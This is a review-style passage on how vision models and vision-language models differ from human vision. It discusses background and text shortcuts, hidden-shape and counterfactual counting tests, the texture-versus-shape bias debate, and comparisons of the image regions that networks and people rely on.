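| ViT-H/14 | 85.7% | 73.1% | 12.6 | 1.9 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 1.9 |

The largest model's error rate on hard photographs is about half the smallest model's, 23.0% compared with 46.8%. The error rate on easy photographs also halves, so the gap between the two rates halves too, but a hard background still nearly doubles the risk of a mistake. Whether scale has reduced the reliance on backgrounds therefore depends partly on whether we measure the difference between the error rates or their ratio. Wang and colleagues also compared each model's accuracy on hard photographs with the usual level for models that are equally accurate on easy ones, and larger models still had an advantage.

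A small gap in accuracy between easy and hard photographs can also be a sign of a weak model. LLaVA-1.5, an early multimodal chatbot, had a gap of ten points when it chose from 20 names, but it recognised only 40.1% of the easy photographs and 30.1% of the hard ones.

Adding more data of the same kind helped much less than making the model larger. When the LAION training set grew from 400 million to 2 billion pairs, hard accuracy rose from 52.2% to 53.2% for ViT-B/16 and from 63.3% to 66.3% for ViT-L/14. The increase was much larger with DataComp, a more strictly filtered web collection. ViT-B/16 rose from 44.1% with a subset of 140 million pairs to 64.2% with the full set of over a billion, and its gap shrank from 21.7 to 16.1 points. However, the run on the full set also processed about ten times as many examples, counting repeats, so the additional images may not be the main cause.

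Filtering seems to matter more than the number of images. ViT-L/14 scored 79.9% on the hard photographs when trained on DataComp, 14 points more than when trained on the larger LAION set. A larger model trained on another filtered collection had the best result, 83.7%, with a gap of 6.6 points. All these models date from 2024 or earlier. *SwordBench* (2026), for example, still uses the hard photographs to test CLIP-type models.

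### Printed text and faces

A test built around backgrounds can't reveal other kinds of shortcuts. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for shortcuts without deciding in advance what they might be. They studied models that learn without category labels, a group in which they include CLIP. These models turn each image into a list of numbers, and images they treat as similar get similar lists. The researchers split the similarity between two images into contributions from pairs of regions, one from each image, to show which parts make the model treat the images as similar.

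CLIP's similarity score for two pictures of garbage trucks relied on a text logo in the lower left corner. To measure the effect, the researchers trained a simple classifier on CLIP's output to sort eight kinds of truck. Its accuracy was 85.0% on the original photographs and 80.5% when they added a logo to every picture, so that the logo no longer helped to distinguish the trucks. This modest drop means that most of the classifier's correct answers did not depend on a logo.

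SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two self-supervised models that learn by comparing crops of images, relied on the truck itself. In pictures of people with fish, though, all three models responded to the people and hardly at all to the fish, and CLIP responded to faces in particular. When the researchers kept only the fish pictures that contained people and balanced the categories, accuracy at naming the fish fell from 82.2% to 78.6% with SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% with Barlow Twins.

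A shortcut in one model can spread to others built on it. One example is a classifier that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays, built on PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP. Its data combined 2,597 older scans from the US National Institutes of Health with 535 scans from a public COVID-19 collection. The classifier reached 88.6% accuracy, with both diagnoses weighted equally. It classified every older scan correctly, but its accuracy on the newer collection was 75.2%, and it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of that collection's cases without the disease. PubMedCLIP had treated COVID-19 scans as similar because of written annotations on the images, and any other classifier built on it could inherit this flaw.

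Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these shortcuts more to the training method than to the data. A person in the middle of a picture tends to remain visible in different crops, which helps SimCLR and Barlow Twins match crops of the same picture, while text and faces help CLIP match images with captions. The explanation is plausible, but CLIP also learned from different images than the other two models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the training method from that of the data.

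*From What to How* (2025) found over 220 cases in which parts of CLIP models contributed to confident but mistaken matches with ImageNet categories. Causes included text in the image, misleading visual associations, and ambiguous names, such as "crane" for a bird or a machine. CLIP resisted misleading visual associations better than simple classifiers trained on labels, but handled text and ambiguous names significantly worse. Larger CLIP models did better overall.

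### Shapes hidden in scenes

A background can also draw a model's attention away from a shape that people see easily. To test this, Hemmat, Davies and colleagues (2024) introduced IllusionBench in *Hidden in Plain Sight*. They gave an image generator the outline of an object and a description of a scene, such as a medieval village, and the generator arranged the parts of the scene to form the outline. The main set contains 6,864 pictures combining 16 object categories with 11 scenes. Two further sets use brand logos and emoji.

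Shape recall is the share of pictures for which the model's answer contains the name of the hidden shape, and scene recall is the share for which it contains the name of the scene. Sixty people who tried samples of the pictures identified between 95.6% and 97.2% of the shapes, depending on the set. They had seen worked examples first, so Hemmat and colleagues use these figures only to confirm that people can see the shapes. Most of the 14 vision-language models in the first study had a shape recall between 10% and 30%, and nearly all named the scene more often than the shape.

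Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, tested a wider range of models on the main set to compare them with networks whose training imitated the development of a child's eyesight. Guessing among 16 shapes would give a shape recall of about 6%.

| Model | Shape recall |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 8.7% |
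| CLIP with a convolutional image network | 16.7% |
| CLIP with a vision transformer (ViT-B/32) | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o | 15.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.5% |

Scene recall for models with conventional training was around 60%. The two CLIP models had higher shape recall than the ResNet-50 but were still far from reliable, despite their web-scale training. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama did poorly even with instructions to look for a shape in the background. These chatbots all date from 2025 or earlier. *UniG2U-Bench* (2026), a newer collection of tests, includes IllusionBench tasks.

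A network of this kind that scores low can still learn to recognise the shapes from suitable examples. Hemmat and colleagues trained CLIP further on pictures from five of the scenes, then tested it on the other six with new outlines. Training only a small classifier on top of CLIP gave at most 22.4% accuracy, while letting all of CLIP's weights change gave up to 73.0%. CLIP's original training had therefore captured only part of the shape information that the network could learn.

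Models also have trouble with shapes that aren't hidden. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) asked models to match identical shapes shown in different orientations, colours, textures or surroundings. GPT, Gemini, Llama and Qwen models all scored much lower than people and had particular trouble with abstract shapes that don't belong to a familiar category.

### Answers from memory

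The identity of an object can be a shortcut. A model that recognises a dog can answer "four" to a question about its legs without counting them, and on ordinary photographs it will nearly always be right. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested this by altering familiar subjects and asking models to count. They added a leg to animals and a stripe to the Adidas logo, and changed flags and game boards. They also used optical illusions altered so that the well-known answer was wrong, and grids with one cell that broke the pattern.

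The five models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All of them correctly answered every question about a set of unaltered pictures. On the main test, they averaged 17.05%, and 75.7% of their answers were the ones the researchers had predicted from common knowledge or from the surrounding pattern. Accuracy on animals with an extra leg was 2.1%. The average would be about 11% without the optical illusions, where a yes-or-no guess is right half the time. People with limited time scored between about 45% and 96%, so some of the questions were hard for them as well.

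A simple readout from the image-processing part of vision-language models could detect the altered number of legs with 95.3% accuracy, so the models' difficulty was not simply a failure to see the details. Removing the background raised the five models' average accuracy from 17% to 38%, and the share of predicted answers fell to 35%. Context that helps a model recognise the subject therefore also seems to encourage the standard answer. Vo and colleagues found similar behaviour in GPT-5 and Grok-4.

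Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, ran a similar test on newer models. They used an image generator to make 554 pairs of pictures, one normal and one altered, such as a rabbit with four ears. Most counts were small, so that counting itself would be easy. The 16 models included GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4. On average, they were right on 91.6% of the normal pictures and 49.5% of the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, though these scores are based on majority votes of 25 people per picture, which hide individual mistakes.

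The average of 49.5% is much higher than the 17% in the earlier study, but this doesn't show that newer models have improved by that much. The pictures are different, and the newer test offered four possible answers. When the models had to supply the number themselves, accuracy was only slightly lower, at 46.8%. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on normal pictures (96.9%) but got 47.5% on altered ones, compared with 64.6% for the strongest version of Gemma 4 and 62.1% for the strongest version of Qwen3.8. Neither study covers the strongest closed models of late 2026.

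The newer models gave the normal count in 77% of their wrong answers about altered pictures. They made this mistake more often when a part was missing than when there was an extra one. Calling a parrot an "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the picture alone was enough to trigger the normal count. Larger versions of the open models usually did better, but Gemma 3 got worse with size. Vo and colleagues had also found that larger versions of Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL tended to be more biased.

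Alzahrani and colleagues also tried to make the models look more carefully. Warning them that some images were altered and telling them to count only what was visible raised average accuracy on the altered images to 53.8%. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted had about the same effect. Most of the tests ran with the models' reasoning mode switched off, which may have lowered some models' scores. But switching it on added only 3.8 points on average in the four models tested that way.

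## Do networks go by texture where people go by shape?

When an object's texture and shape suggest different answers, many convolutional networks trained on ImageNet classify it by texture, while people nearly always classify it by shape. This 2018 result is the best-known evidence that networks and people use different visual strategies. Later experiments suggest that part of the difference came from the design of the test. They also show that the same networks depend heavily on small pieces of an object's outline, and that newer models can behave quite differently.

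Researchers had commonly assumed that convolutional networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this against the idea that texture matters more. There was already reason to suspect texture, because a network can do well on ImageNet without using the overall shape of anything. A BagNet is a version of ResNet-50 that gathers evidence from small patches, so it can't relate distant parts of a picture. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet had the right category among its five best guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the figure was 86.4%, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

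To test this, the team removed the texture from photographs of objects by turning them into black silhouettes and drawings of their edges. Networks recognised far fewer of these than people did. But the networks had trained only on photographs, so they may have done worse simply because such pictures were new to them. The team therefore made pictures that were closer to photographs but in which shape and texture conflicted.

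### How the cue-conflict test works

The pictures come from style transfer, which uses a network already trained to recognise objects. The network's filter responses at each position in one picture record its content, including the outlines. A second picture supplies the texture, which is recorded as how strongly different filters tend to respond together across the whole image, regardless of where they respond. A program then adjusts the pixels of a new image step by step until it matches both records as closely as possible. The result might be a cat with elephant skin.

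Geirhos and colleagues started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures. Both sets covered the same 16 categories: five animals (cat, dog, bear, bird and elephant), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six other objects (chair, clock, bottle, knife, oven and keyboard). The animal textures were mostly close-ups of skin or fur. The textures for man-made objects were often many copies of the object side by side, such as rows of bottles. The team kept only photographs that all four networks in the study classified correctly. They then made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in total. In 80 of these, the shape and texture came from the same category, so the team left them out of the analysis of bias.

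Ten people saw all the images. In each trial, a small square appeared in the centre of the screen for 300 milliseconds, then the image for 200 and a pattern of noise for another 200. The noise was meant to limit further processing in the brain, because the networks passed each image through their layers only once. The participants then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. In its instructions, the team did not mention shape or texture and told them that there was no right or wrong answer. For the networks, the team converted the 1,000 ImageNet categories into the same 16, so that "tabby cat", for example, counted as "cat".

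The score is the shape bias:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

For the cat with elephant skin, "cat" is a shape answer and "elephant" is a texture answer. The calculation excludes any other answer, such as "oven".

| Observer | Answers matching the shape | Answers matching the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
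| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

All four are older convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, and their scores don't represent networks in general. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) reports a shape bias of 0.60 for a large CLIP-type model trained on 2 billion LAION pairs, and 0.99 for Imagen, an image generator that researchers adapted to classify pictures.

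To check their results, Geirhos and colleagues told a separate group of ten people to answer by shape. This group gave almost the same answers as the first. Another ten, told to answer by texture, still showed a substantial shape bias. A network trained on Open Images, another large collection of labelled photographs, had a texture bias similar to that of its ImageNet counterpart, so the effect is not unique to ImageNet.

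The team also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings, and its shape bias rose to 81%. They concluded that the texture bias came from the training images, not the network's design. This conclusion is often overlooked. For example, *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (Sawada, Iwata and Okuda, 2026) still describes texture bias as inherent to the convolutional architecture.

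### Local and global shape

The shape-bias score treats shape as a single cue. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) distinguish local shape, such as the curve of a handle, from global shape, the way the parts fit together. They tested AlexNet and VGG-19, both trained on ImageNet.

Their own conflict test gave a mixed result. They filled 40 silhouettes with the surface of another object, such as a teapot with the dimples of a golf ball. VGG-19 rated the texture's category as more probable than the shape's in 23 pictures and less probable in 17. It favored the shape for 14 of the 20 man-made objects but only three of the 20 animals. The network's first guess matched the shape in five pictures and the texture in four, so neither cue had much influence in most cases.

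VGG-19 also did badly on pictures with little or no normal texture. The right category was among its five best guesses for only two of 20 glass figurines and two of 40 outline drawings, although people recognised these pictures easily. It managed 20 out of 40 with black silhouettes, so it must have been using the contours. Its mistakes suggested that it was responding to the kinds of edges in a picture rather than the overall shape. For example, it mistook a bear, drawn mostly with straight edges, for a warplane and a stretcher, which also have straight edges but are shaped nothing like a bear.

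To test this idea, Baker and colleagues took six silhouettes that VGG-19 had classified correctly and rearranged their parts, which destroyed the overall form but kept most of the local edges. VGG-19 still had the right answer among its five best guesses for five of the six. For the sixth, a shirt, its guesses included "sweatshirt". People who saw the rearranged silhouettes for one second named only 23% of them. When the team instead gave the original silhouettes jagged edges, VGG-19 got none right, while people named 92%.

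A follow-up by the same group, *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, restates the conclusion that these networks use local contour features but seem to have no access to global shape. Six silhouettes and one network are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. The average probability of the right answer was more than twice as high for the intact silhouettes, so rearranging the parts did have some effect. The network also had five guesses out of 1,000 categories, whereas people wrote down a single answer and might reasonably have declined to call rearranged camel parts a camel. The jagged edges removed a useful cue but also added a misleading one, and VGG-19 often mistook the jagged silhouettes for poodles and other curly-haired dogs.

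### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, have three objections to the design of the cue-conflict test:

- Style transfer doesn't isolate texture. What it adds to the picture also includes colour and pieces of outline, such as recognisable parts of chairs.
- It adds the texture to the background as well as to the object. Convolutional networks combine evidence from across the image, so a texture that fills the whole picture has an advantage over a shape that occupies only part of it.
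- The icons that people clicked on were small silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

In a control experiment that helps to assess the last two objections, Geirhos and colleagues originally also tested silhouettes filled with another object's texture on a plain white background. The networks' texture bias was weaker on these pictures, as the second objection would predict, though the two kinds of picture differ in other ways too. People still went mostly by shape, but they used the same icons, so this doesn't settle the third objection.

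Burgert and colleagues also make the more basic point that a conflict between cues shows which cue wins, but not how much an observer needs it. In the earlier cow-and-camel calculation, the background decides every conflict, but losing it would only lower a classifier's accuracy from 95% to 90% if the classifier could still use the shape.

They therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 photographs, 50 from each of the same 16 categories. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but largely preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into a grid of squares and shuffling them. A 3 by 3 grid gives pieces about 75 pixels wide, large enough to hold a whole face or wheel, so it mainly breaks up global shape. A 6 by 6 grid gives pieces about 37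 pixels wide and breaks up local shape as well.

Twenty people took part. Each saw only one version of any photograph, again for 200 milliseconds. They chose from a list of words rather than icons and could also answer "not clear". The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| Observer | Large pieces shuffled | Small pieces shuffled | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
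|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, newer training recipe | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet, another convolutional network | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ViT, a vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP with a vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

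Shuffling small pieces of the image hurt the standard ResNet-50 far more than smoothing the texture did. If the network relied mainly on texture, shuffling should have done little harm, because it leaves the texture inside each piece intact. The BagNets show that a network can do well on ImageNet using patches about this size, but the standard ResNet-50 evidently doesn't work in quite the same way.

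ResNet-50 did much better with a newer training recipe, so its dependence on local shape is not a fixed property of the architecture. But newer training doesn't always remove that dependence. EfficientNet kept only 24% of its accuracy when small pieces of the image were shuffled, even though its training included Google's collection of about 300 million images. CLIP came closest to people overall.

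People's recognition also suffered more from shuffling small pieces than from any other change, but very little from shuffling large ones. They could hardly recognise rearranged silhouettes, but a silhouette offers only its outline, while a large piece of a photograph can be enough to identify a dog. People can use global shape when they have to, but they don't seem to need it for most ordinary photographs.

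The contrast between 80% and 28% may be misleading, partly because the two changes were not equally strong. By the researchers' measures, smoothing left about half of the texture, while shuffling small pieces left less than a fifth of the shape. A stronger smoothing filter might have reduced the network's performance more, although it would also have damaged the edges.

Shuffling also creates artificial lines where the pieces meet. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues drew similar lines over intact photographs. With an 8 by 8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 54% with the lines alone and 7% with the pieces shuffled, so the lines caused much, but not all, of its loss in accuracy. ConvNeXtV2 scored 91% with the lines and 35% with the pieces shuffled, so most of its loss came from moving the pieces.

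The scoring rule made the networks look worse too. A network's answer counted only if the network gave it a probability above 50%. When the researchers accepted the most probable answer regardless of its probability, the score with small pieces shuffled rose from 28% to 36% for the standard ResNet-50, and from 65% to 75% for ConvNeXtV2. ConvNeXtV2's new score is about the same as people's.

Texture also matters more when the categories are finer. When Burgert and colleagues tested a standard ResNet-50 on all 1,000 ImageNet categories, it kept an average of 62% of its accuracy with texture reduced, compared with 80% on the 16 broad categories. It kept only 24% when small pieces of the images were shuffled, so local shape still mattered more than texture. A plausible reason for the greater role of texture is that ImageNet includes many dog breeds with similar outlines.

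Sawada and colleagues compared a standard convolutional network with a version whose filters cover a wider area, which makes it rely more on shape. The modified network was 3.1 points more accurate on sketches but 26.5 points less accurate on dog breeds (45.0% versus 71.5%). Using texture to identify a breed is reasonable, even if a person would look at something else.

### Could people recognise the textures?

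Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, tested whether people could recognise the cues in the original cue-conflict images. They asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in a sample of the images. People identified the intended shape 78% of the time and the intended texture 42% of the time. Agreement between people was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

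Geirhos and colleagues had already noted that many of the images seemed hard for people and networks alike. People had recognised nearly all of the original texture photographs, so the low figure for texture means that style transfer must have removed much of the information, at least to human eyes. Part of the 95.9% may therefore reflect textures that people couldn't identify. Unrecognisable textures may also partly explain why the group told to answer by texture still showed a shape bias, which the researchers took as a sign that people find it very hard to ignore shape.

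People and networks still differ, because the networks often gave the texture's category. But style transfer defines texture by the filter responses of a trained network, so it may preserve the patterns that other networks can use, even if people can't see what those patterns represent.

### What the ratio hides

Kim and colleagues also object that the shape-bias formula measures only how often a network identifies shape relative to texture. Suppose one network identifies the shape in 8% of the images and the texture in 2%, while another identifies the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. Both have a shape bias of 0.8, although the second identifies each cue ten times as often. A network's shape bias can also rise because it has become worse at using texture, even if its use of shape has not improved.

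Wolff and colleagues raised the shape bias of a CLIP-type model without changing the model, simply by blurring the test images. The more they blurred the images, the higher the shape bias became, because blurring removes fine texture and leaves the larger forms.

Another problem is that the test allows only 16 categories. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", the test ignores "rabbit" and records "cat", which may then count as a shape answer. With all 1,000 categories allowed, the ImageNet convolutional networks that Kim and colleagues tested identified, on average, the shape in 4% of images and the texture in 21%. With the restriction, the averages were 20% and 30%. But the effect on the final score can be small. ResNet-50's shape bias was 0.19 without the restriction and 0.22 with it.

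Their alternative, REFINED-BIAS, uses separate pictures for shape and texture. It has ten categories with distinctive shapes, such as clock and hourglass, and ten with distinctive textures, such as strawberry and brain coral. The team collected 6,000 photographs, 300 for each category. For the shape categories, they traced the object's contours in white on black. For the texture categories, they cut patches from inside the object and rearranged them so no outline remained. People agreed much more closely on these pictures, with scores of 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture.

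The new measure depends on where the right category comes in the network's full ranking of 1,000. If *r* is its rank for a given picture, the picture scores 1/*r*, and the network's sensitivity to a cue is the average over all the pictures of that cue:

sensitivity = (1/*N*) × (1/*r*₁ + 1/*r*₂ + … + 1/*r*ₙ)

Here *N* is the number of pictures. If the right category comes first for one picture, second for another and hundredth for a third, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.50. Plain accuracy would be 0.33, because it counts second and hundredth place as equally wrong. The shape preference is the shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the shape and texture sensitivities. It is still a ratio, but the sensitivities are reported next to it.

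| Network trained on ImageNet | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape preference, new test | Shape bias, old test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet with 9-pixel patches | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| VGG-16 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| ResNet-152, a deeper version | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| Inception V3 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| ResNet-50 trained to resist invisible changes | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.74 |

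The BagNet, which can't use overall shape, scores very low on both tests. The ordinary ResNet-50 is strongly texture-biased on the old test but balanced on the new one. The last row is a real example of the problem with the ratio. Training this ResNet-50 to resist the invisible alterations used in adversarial examples raised its shape bias from 0.22 to 0.74, even though its sensitivity to shape fell from 0.56 to 0.43.

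The convolutional networks whose units can respond to a larger area of the picture were generally more sensitive to shape and less to texture. Architecture may therefore play some part, although these networks also differ in other ways. OpenCLIP models trained on LAION and the self-supervised DINOv2 models consistently had a shape preference above 0.5.

None of the pictures in REFINED-BIAS has conflicting shape and texture cues, so it measures how well a network can use each cue alone and can't show which cue the network would follow in a conflict. People named 99% of the shape pictures and 87% of the texture pictures. Putting these accuracies into the same ratio gives people a shape preference of about 0.53, close to ResNet-50's 0.50. The comparison is rough, because people chose from a short list of categories, but it suggests that the ratio captures little of the difference between people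 and networks.

The balance between the two sensitivities also depends on how hard the chosen shape and texture categories are. Kim and colleagues validated the test partly by checking that it showed a stronger shape preference after training methods expected to increase the use of shape. It did, but this is good evidence only if those expectations were right. When the researchers used categories with less distinctive shapes and textures, most of the expected effects were no longer statistically significant.

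### Which claim survives?

In style-transfer images, several older ImageNet networks usually follow the texture, while people follow the shape and often can't identify the texture at all. This preference for texture isn't common to all networks, or even to all convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Inception V3, for example, divides its answers about equally between texture and shape on the original test. The newer experiments don't contradict the finding about the older networks, because a network can follow texture when it conflicts with shape and still cope well when texture is faint.

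The claim that networks depend on local shape has better support, at least for VGG-19 and the standard ResNet-50, because the results with altered silhouettes and shuffled photographs both point to it. People use local evidence as well as global shape, since they recognised nearly all the photographs with large pieces shuffled. The clearer difference is that people can fall back on the overall form when local contours are damaged, as they did with the jagged silhouettes, and these networks largely can't.

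Even this difference varies with the model and its training. When small pieces of the images were shuffled, ResNet-50 kept 28% of its accuracy after standard training and 62% after a newer training recipe, while CLIP kept 76%, matching people. But similar CLIP models found only about one in six of the shapes hidden in the scenes of IllusionBench, which people could see easily. CLIP therefore recognizes images about as well as people when local shape is damaged, but is much worse than people at finding a global shape made up of unrelated parts.

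## Do networks use the same parts of an image as people?

In ordinary photographs, the parts that matter to a network overlap only modestly with the parts people pick out, and beyond a certain level of accuracy the best-matching networks overlap less. The evidence comes from feature-importance maps, mostly the work of one research group at Brown University. Unlike the tests with silhouettes or shuffled pieces, these maps describe intact photographs. They show which parts of an image an observer uses but not how the observer interprets them, and the results depend a good deal on how researchers draw the maps.

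### Two guessing games

In *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?*, Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues (2017) introduced Clicktionary, an online game for two people. The teacher sees a photograph, while the student sees a blank square and has to type the name of the object. As the teacher drags the mouse over the photograph, patches of it appear on the student's screen, each 18 pixels wide in a picture 300 pixels wide. Pairs that need fewer patches get a better score.

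The teacher has to place each new patch close to the last one. Patches keep appearing until the student names the object or gives up, so it is important to start in the right place. A photograph's importance map shows the average number of patches at each pixel across all the pairs who played it. For a picture of glasses, the frame was more important than the lenses.

Two rounds of the game, with 46 and 14 players, covered 200 ImageNet photographs. The players' maps agreed closely. When the researchers randomly split each round's players into two groups, the groups' maps had a correlation of 0.88 in the first round and 0.79 in the second, where 1 is perfect agreement.

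Collecting a larger dataset this way proved too difficult because two players had to be online at the same time. In *Learning what and where to attend*, Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018) therefore replaced one player, the student, with a network, VGG-16, and called the new game ClickMe. The remaining player sees the object's name and paints the parts of the photograph most informative for recognising it. The round ends when the right category is among the network's five best guesses, or after seven seconds. Over about eight months in 2017, 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 ImageNet photographs.

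ClickMe collected an average of only 2.4 maps per photograph, so a single ClickMe map is less reliable than a Clicktionary map. Still, two players' maps of the same photograph had an average correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.18 for maps of two different photographs. Players nearly always marked an animal's face, even on snakes. On vehicles and other objects, they favoured the front and parts such as wheels, engines and cockpits.

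### How a network's map is made and scored

Fel and colleagues needed a network map that they could compute in the same way for many different designs, and chose the gradient. For a given photograph, a program works out how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the network's score for a category. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the pixels vary. If *s* is the score and *x*ᵢ is the value of pixel *i*, then

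importance of pixel *i* = size of ∂*s*/∂*x*ᵢ

The numbers in a gradient map and a click map are in different units, so the comparison uses only their order. Spearman's rank correlation ranks the pixels of each map from most to least important and measures how well the two rankings agree. If *d* is the difference between a pixel's two ranks, *n* is the number of pixels and there are no ties, the formula is

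ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of all *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Suppose a photograph of a dog had only five regions. People rank them in the order face, ears, legs, body, background. A network ranks them body, face, ears, background, legs. The ranks differ by 1 for the face, 1 for the ears, 2 for the legs, 3 for the body and 1 for the background. The squared differences sum to 16, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 96/120 = 0.2.

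People's maps don't agree perfectly either. When Fel and colleagues repeatedly split the ClickMe players into two groups, the groups' maps had an average correlation of 0.66. They divided each network's average correlation by this figure, so the network in the example would score 0.2/0.66, or about 30%. A score of 100% would mean a network's maps match people's maps as well as people's maps match each other.

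### Higher accuracy, lower agreement

None of the 84 networks came near 100%. DenseNet121, a convolutional network, came closest with 38%. ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, had the highest ImageNet accuracy, 85.8%, but its maps scored only 22%. The 38% and 22% scores correspond to correlations of about 0.25 and 0.15 before division by human agreement. People marked more of the object's parts, such as the blade of a shovel, and less of the surroundings than the networks did.

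Less accurate networks can score low too. BagNet33, which uses 33-pixel patches, also scored 22%, with an ImageNet accuracy of 63%. The trade-off that Fel and colleagues describe concerns the best match to people at each level of accuracy. That best match improves with accuracy up to DenseNet121 and then declines. Many networks, both accurate and inaccurate, fall below it and match people poorly.

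The same decline appeared when the team used the Clicktionary maps, and when they shrank the ClickMe and network maps by a factor of 4 or 16 before comparing them. Because clicks are imprecise, networks and people might have marked slightly different pixels of the same feature, such as an eye. If that were the cause, the decline should have disappeared with the coarser maps.

### Recognising an animal from a few parts

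Fel and colleagues ran a second experiment to compare how people and networks use the evidence, not just where they find it. They showed 199 people partly visible pictures from Clicktionary and asked them to decide whether each contained an animal.

The team used 100 pictures with animals and 100 without. They began with the pixel that the Clicktionary players had found most important and uncovered a growing region around it, favouring other important pixels. The uncovered region held between 1% and 100% of the important pixels and was always centred on the screen. The rest was noise made by scrambling the photograph. The pictures were in greyscale so that people could not rely on colour. Each picture appeared for 400 milliseconds, and people had 550 milliseconds from its onset to press a key (the paper's appendix gives 650). The short time limit, like the noise in the cue-conflict test,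 was meant to keep the brain's processing brief.

The networks saw the same pictures, and a network's answer counted as "animal" if the most probable of the 1,000 ImageNet categories was an animal. The researchers plotted each observer's accuracy, as a percentage of that observer's accuracy on intact pictures, against the share of important pixels visible. Fel and colleagues define the mismatch between a network and people as the squared distance between their curves. If people reached 80% of their accuracy on intact pictures at some level and a network reached 60%, that level would add 0.2², or 0.04.

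The more accurate networks again tended to match people less well. BagNet33 came closest to the human curve. A standard vision transformer needed more of the important pixels than people did to reach the same relative accuracy.

The experiment doesn't fully separate how observers use evidence from where they find it. People had chosen the visible parts, so a network that relies on other parts was at a disadvantage. Scrambled noise was also unfamiliar to networks trained on photographs, much as silhouettes were in the early tests of texture bias. BagNet33's good performance may not be evidence of a humanlike strategy. It never combines distant parts of a picture, so it may have done well only because it loses little when one small region is visible.

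The three tests also rank the networks differently. Across networks, the correlation was 0.77 between ClickMe and Clicktionary scores and 0.51 between ClickMe and rapid task scores. The correlation between Clicktionary and rapid task scores was only 0.21 and not statistically significant, although the rapid task used Clicktionary's maps. The general decline appears in all three tests, but a network's rank on one does not reliably predict its rank on another.

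### Hundreds of newer networks

In 2025, Linsley and colleagues repeated the map comparison on hundreds of networks from TIMM, a public library covering about a decade of designs. Some were first trained on much larger collections than ImageNet, including captioned web images, but all finished training on ImageNet. The researchers used smoothed gradients, which reduce the speckle in an ordinary gradient map.

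The best match was a ResNet-50 that had been through adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist invisible changes to its input. (It is named as a ResNet-50 in the article's main text but as a Wide ResNet-50, a version with more units per layer, in the captions.) It captured about 50% of the variance in people's maps. The match fell steeply among networks more accurate than this one. The researchers report that these more accurate networks had begun to use background textures, statistics of the whole image and even labels. In their example maps, a standard vision transformer responds to watermarks and backgrounds, while people mark the object. These examples show that the networks can use such features, but not how often they do.

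The 50% may not be an improvement on DenseNet121's 38%. The two percentages are probably on the same scale, because in the ClickMe paper Linsley and colleagues called the ratio of a network's correlation to the human one "variability" explained. But the later study used a different kind of gradient and a different set of networks. The 2022 set also included 13 networks trained to resist noise or adversarial examples, and none of them beat DenseNet121. The top-scoring network therefore seems to depend on the method or the sample. The finding that the match declines at high accuracy is more stable.

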